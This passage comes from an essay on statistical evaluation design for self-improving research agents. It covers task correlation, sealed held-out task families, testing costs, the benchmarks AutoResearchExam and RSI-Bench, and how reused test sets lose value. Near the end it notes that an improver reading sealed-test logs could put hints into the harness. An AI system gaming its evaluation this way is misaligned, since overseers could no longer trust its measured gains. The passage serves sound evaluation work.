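On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu recommends estimating the correlation in advance with a pilot study that uses several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With 15 source questions, the predicted increase in the standard deviation was usually between 11% too low and 16% too high, while with six it could be 38% too low. Results from earlier systems can replace the pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, three earlier submissions were enough to predict the typical increase for other submissions to within about 1%, although individual predictions varied more.

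To plan how to measure improvement, the evaluator needs the correlation between gains rather than the correlations between scores that Qiu reports, and can estimate it from the outer loop's grades.

Earlier data are also useful for analysing the results of a test that covers few families. Qiu compared two kinds of 95% interval for tests with only two repositories. Intervals based on those repositories alone contained the true score 53% of the time, compared with about 94% for intervals widened using the correlation from earlier submissions.

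### A worked design

Suppose a company wants to know whether its outer loop produces agents that are better at research in general, and to detect an average gain of 0.10. It collects 37 task families, draws ten at random for selection, and keeps the other 27 out of the outer loop.

| Part of the design | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Selection tasks | 10 families × 3 tasks | The gain on the tasks that shaped the agent |
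| Sealed tasks from the same families | 10 families × 3 tasks | The gain on new tasks of a familiar kind |
| Sealed tasks from the other families | 27 families × 3 tasks | The gain on new kinds of task |
| Reruns of the outer loop | 4 loops of 99 rewrites | How much the final agent depends on luck |

The random draw makes the left-out families comparable to the selection families. If the company had kept its hardest families for the test, a smaller gain there might reflect their difficulty. The company also randomly chooses which three tasks to seal within each of the ten selection families.

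After the loops finish, each of the four final agents runs three times on each of the 141 tasks. The starting agent runs 12 times on each task, so that each final agent can be compared with a separate set of three starting-agent runs. The new runs on the selection tasks replace the grades that the loops used, so lucky runs in the loops no longer inflate the measured gain on those tasks.

If an agent gains 0.20 on the selection tasks but only 0.05 on each set of sealed tasks, the loop has mostly fitted individual tasks. If it gains 0.20 on the selection tasks, 0.18 on sealed tasks from the same families and 0.02 on sealed tasks from the left-out families, the improvement would be real but confined to the selection families. The standard error of one agent's gain on the left-out families is about 0.035, just small enough to detect a gain of 0.10 with 80% power.

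By the standard of Chen and colleagues, showing that gains accumulate from round to round requires the company to also test the agents from intermediate rounds on the sealed tasks. Four reruns can support only a modest claim about the method. If all four final agents improve, the lower bound on the share of loops that produce an improvement is 0.47, by the same formula as for tasks. If the average gain varies between loops with a standard deviation of 0.10, four loops are enough to reliably detect only an average gain of about 0.17, and detecting a gain of 0.10 would take 27 loops. With a standard deviation of 0.05, eight would be enough.

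The company could draw a new set of ten families for each loop to find out how much the result depends on the selection suite. But every family would then need six tasks instead of three, for a total of 222 tasks.

### What the design costs

Srikanth and colleagues capped an agent's cost at $5 per task attempt on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench. At that price, a loop that grades 100 versions three times on each of 30 tasks costs $45,000, and four loops cost $180,000. The final sealed tests take 3,384 attempts and cost about $17,000, which adds less than a tenth to the computing bill. A stronger language model raises both figures. Srikanth and colleagues allowed $20 per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

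Building the tasks could easily cost more than testing on them. If so, the company should use more than three repeats per task. But in the earlier example, where building a task cost as much as 20 runs, using three repeats cost only about 12% more than using the best number. The company can also spread the cost of building a task over several evaluations, as long as the task stays fresh.

Testing claims about the method or the improver is much more expensive because each observation is a full loop. The 27 loops would cost about $1.2 million. A swap test that runs each improver three times from each of ten starting points needs 60 loops, or $2.7 million. Srikanth and colleagues called a definitive version of their swap test prohibitively costly because it would require more loops and testing each loop's final agent on external benchmarks.

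### AutoResearchExam and RSI-Bench

Two recent benchmarks for research agents have some features of this design. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives an agent 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks. After every submission, the agent sees its score on validation data but not its score on separate test data. *RSI-Bench* covers a wider range of fields, including quantum computing, protein structure and rail dispatching. Its agents may improve a method, a model's weights or an agent harness. A separate container without internet access then runs the finished work on hidden data.

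| | AutoResearchExam | RSI-Bench | Worked design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 29 | 110 in 51 scenarios and 15 domains, a few still planned | 141 in 37 families |
| Feedback during a task | A validation score after each submission | Self-checks on visible data | Public scores |
| Submissions allowed | Unlimited | Unlimited self-checks, then one final submission | One final solution per attempt |
| What stays hidden | Test data for each task | Test data for each task | Test data, and 111 whole tasks |

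AutoResearchExam's main measure is the average hidden test score over the 24 hours,

$$\mathrm{AUARC}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_i r_i\,\Delta t_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the test score of the leading submission during interval $i$, $\Delta t_i$ is the length of the interval and $H$ is the total time. The leading submission is the one with the best validation score so far. An early improvement therefore counts for more than a late one. Bespoke Labs also calculates AUARC from the validation scores and reports the relative gap between the two. The intervals for this gap come from resampling tasks, so they reflect differences between tasks as well as run noise. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting.

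Across models, more submissions went with slightly lower test results (a correlation of −0.26). Unlimited submissions seem risky because an agent could keep trying until it gets a lucky validation score, and a few model averages can't rule out that frequent submission leads to overfitting in some runs.

If its 29 tasks were independent and the earlier variances applied, AutoResearchExam could detect an average gain of 0.14 with three runs per task and 0.10 with unlimited runs. With three runs per task and a correlation of 0.4, *RSI-Bench* could detect a gain of about 0.08 if its 51 scenarios behave like families, or about 0.11 if its 15 domains do.

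Both benchmarks hide data but not the tasks, so an outer loop could use all the tasks for selection. They can serve as fresh tasks only for an agent whose developers didn't use them. AutoResearchExam is also too slow for an outer loop. One pass through all 29 tasks takes 696 hours of agent time, so grading 100 versions once would take almost eight years of agent time. It is better suited to testing a few finished agents.

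### How a sealed set wears out

A sealed set loses value each time its results influence further development. Suppose a team learns only whether its agent passed each test before continuing to work on it. After nine tests there are $2^9$ possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could have led to a different tenth agent. Across all ten rounds, there are $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^9 = 1{,}023$ tests that could arise, and the evaluator can keep the overall error rate at 5% by dividing that 5% among them. The table gives the number of independent tasks needed to detect a gain of 0.10 with three runs per task.

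| Use of the sealed set | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One test | 55 |
| Ten tests of agents that were all finished before the first test | 94 |
| Ten tests, with a pass or fail after each one guiding further work | 170 |

If the evaluator reveals a score with 100 possible values instead of pass or fail, the same calculation gives about 700 tasks. This is a worst-case figure, and the normal approximation behind it is rough for such small error rates. It still shows why an evaluator should reveal as little as possible.

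Sun and colleagues derive a similar result for REUSE, their promotion rule for reused tasks. For pass/fail tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $d$ is the share on which the two agents' outcomes differ and $\delta$ is the error allowance for that test. The allowance shrinks with each round and promotion. With 100 tasks, one candidate per round, an overall error rate of 5% and $d=0.3$, the smallest detectable gain is 0.17 in the first round. By round 20, after three promotions, it is 0.34.

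The evaluator could instead use each sealed task only once. The 170 tasks would provide three separate tests of 55 tasks each, and the evaluator could publish every score, so this is better for occasional evaluations with detailed results. Reusing all 170 tasks would allow ten tests, which is better for frequent checks during development, but the team could learn only whether it passed or failed each one.

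These calculations assume that only the reported result leaks. If detailed records leak too, a task can stop being a useful test much sooner. In an experiment on 22 of AutoResearchExam's tasks, Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned in earlier attempts into a one-sentence hint. The hint raised Claude Opus 5's average test score after 200 turns from 0.441 to 0.547, while a full-length run without it reached 0.592. The hint therefore produced about 70% of the gain from the longer run. An improver that reads the logs could put such hints into the harness, so the company should keep all records of the sealed tests away from it.

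Publishing a task also lets developers see it and eventually puts it in the training data of new language models. According to Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam*, the official harness has been available since 15 September 2026, so any team can now run the exam as often as it likes. An evaluator using a public benchmark as a fresh test should therefore ask the agent's developers whether they have run it before and whether the results affected the agent. The evaluator should also keep some tasks unpublished, because developers may not know what was in their language model's training data.
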